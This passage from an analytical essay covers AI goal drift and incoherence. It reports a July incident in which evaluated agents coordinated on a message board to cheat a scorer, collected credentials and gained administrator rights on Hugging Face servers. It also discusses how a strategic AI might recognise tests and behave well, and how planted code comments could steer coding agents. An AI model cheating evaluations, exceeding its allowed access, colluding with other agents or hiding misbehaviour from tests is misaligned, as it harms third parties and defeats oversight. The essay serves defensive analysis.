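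*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests a different reason for the link between scatter and longer reasoning. For many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the scatter may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

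Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing on these tasks, a limit they acknowledge and the most important one for a hostile AI. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's training had rewarded some cheating before the July attack, so the study may be a poor guide to agents like those.

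### How well do agents keep to a goal?

Experiments on goal drift test whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions, then used news articles and emails to push it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to change.

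The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. The researchers repeated each test 20 times with different random settings. When the instructions simply stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift.

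Agents had more difficulty returning to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable shares in 240 runs, some of which had 64 steps of the temporary goal. Agents more often failed to sell their old shares than bought new unsuitable ones. An agent that has drifted from its goal may therefore continue what it was already doing.

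In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had the model continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, drifted too. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the experiments.

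Something similar may have happened in July, when agents read a message board full of plans for cheating and quickly joined in. The comparison is loose, because the July agents were reading messages from other agents, whereas the test models were continuing a history presented as their own. Most of the July agents had also been looking for a way to cheat before they found the board.

An AI agent's drift from its instructions can favor some values over others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of competing values. The agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either one. Violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure. A defender who knew a model's preferences might therefore predict which instructions it would drop first. An attacker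 could use the same knowledge, for example by planting code comments that describe a fake security problem.

All three studies tested goals that researchers had written into the instructions. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that goals acquired in training might behave differently. A strategic AI adversary could well have acquired its goal in training. Such a goal might drift less, because the same weights produce every step of the run, but nobody has shown whether it would.

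### What did the July agents want?

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. The analysts recorded every reason they found in each agent's reasoning, so most agents appear under more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
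| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring because an opportunity had appeared | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Still, 97 out of 100 is a high figure for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and few human groups of that size would agree so closely on why they were there.

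The agents agreed much less on how the attack would help them. Wijk and colleagues found that many had no clear explanation and broadly hoped to find something interesting to share. The agent that first ran a command on a Hugging Face server knew that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing. It reasoned that other records might contain new ideas, that it had plenty of budget left, and that it could help the wider group. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host the programs they were supposed to attack, but the investigators couldn't find out why they thought so.

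Hugging Face became a target almost by chance. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another AI model's attempts at the related benchmark CyberGym, and asked the board about it. An analyst reasoning from a state's interests would have had no grounds to expect this. Someone who knew which test the agents were taking could have made a better prediction, because a site that stores benchmark data is an obvious place to look for clues about a benchmark.

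The interest in credentials "in general" might be an early sign of what Arike and colleagues call intrinsification, in which an AI adopts a means to its goal as a goal in itself. Such an AI would keep collecting access after the test stopped mattering to it. The July evidence doesn't show this, since nearly all the agents also aimed to learn about the scorer.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

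Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tests to gain information for the others. In one kind of experiment, an agent tried to shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this didn't work, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. One agent got permission from another to try it, on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

The agents differed in how willing they were to take such risks:

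- One agent promised to run the experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it weighed its reluctance against fairness to the others and appears to have agreed.
- Another had a very large budget left and worried about losing its own chance to pass. Other agents persuaded it, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational."
- The agent that had invented the trip-wire, the script for learning about the scorer, deleted its own copy minutes before submitting its answer. It had decided that the risk to its score outweighed the small benefit.

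In these cases, aims varied between instances and wavered within a run. The cases also complicate the idea that an agent's aim ends with its episode. An agent that set up a trip-wire was acting for a result that would arrive after its own run had ended, and at least one noted that it would never see that result.

This is still far from the lasting aim that Carlsmith describes. The agents were helping others in the same set of tests over a few days, and many believed they had already lost their own chance of passing. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together on some tasks, so their altruism may have been a habit from training rather than a considered aim.

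### Would an incoherent AI be easier to catch?

In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the *Hot Mess* researchers argued that random failure is safer than consistent failure. If most of a model's error is random, a bad goal it pursues in one instance probably won't last long or reappear in the next. Hostile plans that need many steps would then tend to fail.

If a plan needs ten episodes in a row, and each new instance has an 80 per cent chance of continuing it, the plan has only about an 11 per cent chance of being completed (0.8^10). If the AI starts 100 such plans independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but about 89 will fail. The failed plans may leave unexplained accounts, half-finished tools and contradictory messages that defenders might notice. A human team with a steady mission would leave fewer abandoned attempts.

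Incoherence would therefore probably make a long campaign easier to notice. It would help defenders much less against an attack that can succeed quickly. The July agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator rights within hours. An aim that lasts a day is enough for that, and losing the aim later would not reduce the damage already done.

Incoherence also matters less if the AI is very capable. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the *Hot Mess* researchers, that an actor's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, an AI with a capability of 10 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 3, while a human team with a capability of 3 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has one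 of 2.4.

Groups of instances can also correct some of their random errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers across several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, so the average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of one. They caution that this is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. The July agents did something comparable when they reproduced one another's discoveries or asked for vetoes before acting. But neither averaging nor voting removes an error that all the instances share.

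A shared situation can also make instances act alike, even without a lasting common goal. The July agents had received similar tasks, many of them impossible, and had read the same paper about the benchmark. Error-incoherence, a measure from *The Hot Mess of AI*, is the share of error due to variance, and it gives a rough idea of how consistent the agents were. If joining the attack counts as the error and a share p of agents join, the error is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined, so their error-incoherence was less than 10 per cent.

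Hägele and colleagues studied separate attempts, whereas the July agents were reading one another's messages, so the two results don't conflict. But the July case shows that defenders can't assume that instances will disagree about an attack just because no sponsor has given them a common mission.

If an AI's aims are erratic, defenders can't predict its targets. It might attack a company that no state has reason to attack, and such a company may have weak defences. Analysts would also find it harder to identify the attacker by asking who benefits. That would be a serious loss if tactics also reveal less about the attacker once everyone uses the same agents, as Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects in Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*.

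A stable aim doesn't always make targets predictable either. In the same article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI predicts that criminals will tell a powerful, unrestricted model to make money by any means necessary. That mission would be stable, but defenders could infer little from it about whom the model would attack.

### Is an incoherent AI still a strategic adversary?

A strategic AI adversary makes plans, so its aims have to last at least as long as those plans. An AI whose aims changed every few minutes could cause serious accidents, but it wouldn't be a strategic adversary, and we could learn little about strategic adversaries from its clumsiness.

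How long a strategic adversary's aim must last depends on its plan. An aim that lasts a few hours is enough to steal a password and use it. Behaving well throughout training in order to act months later requires the kind of aim Carlsmith describes. The July agents fall between these cases. Their aim was to cheat, which OpenAI opposed, and they planned how to do it over several days. They were strategic about deceiving the scorer but did little to plan for human investigators.

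An aim can also persist when no single instance holds it for long. It may survive as a tendency in the model's weights or in notes that one agent leaves for another. A recurring situation can have the same effect. If a developer keeps giving impossible tasks to a model that tends to cheat, new agents may mount similar attacks without knowing about the earlier ones. An outside victim would see what looks like a persistent campaign and might waste time searching for a leader or a long-term plan.

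To find the cause, the developer could give fresh instances of the model solvable tasks and no access to earlier notes. If the attacks stopped, the developer could restore the notes and the impossible tasks separately to see which brought the attacks back. If the model kept seeking the same result in unrelated tasks, the aim would more likely be in its weights. A strategic adversary might recognise the experiment and behave well, so an absence of attacks would be weaker evidence than a repeated attack.

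An erratic AI and a patient adversary call for different precautions. Tight limits on what an agent can reach and quick ways to undo its actions reduce the harm from an erratic AI, even when nobody can predict what it will do. Those limits also hinder a patient adversary, but catching one requires records that go back months and tests it can't easily recognise.

Defenders would be unwise to assume that AI agents will stay incoherent. Menon and colleagues note that agents' inability to hold a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk of deception, and that this limit would disappear if agents could resist drift. Their results suggest that newer models already resist ordinary pressure much better than GPT-4o mini did. Developers have a strong reason to keep improving this, because customers want agents that stay on task for days. A model that keeps to its user's goal more reliably may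 also keep to a hostile goal more reliably.
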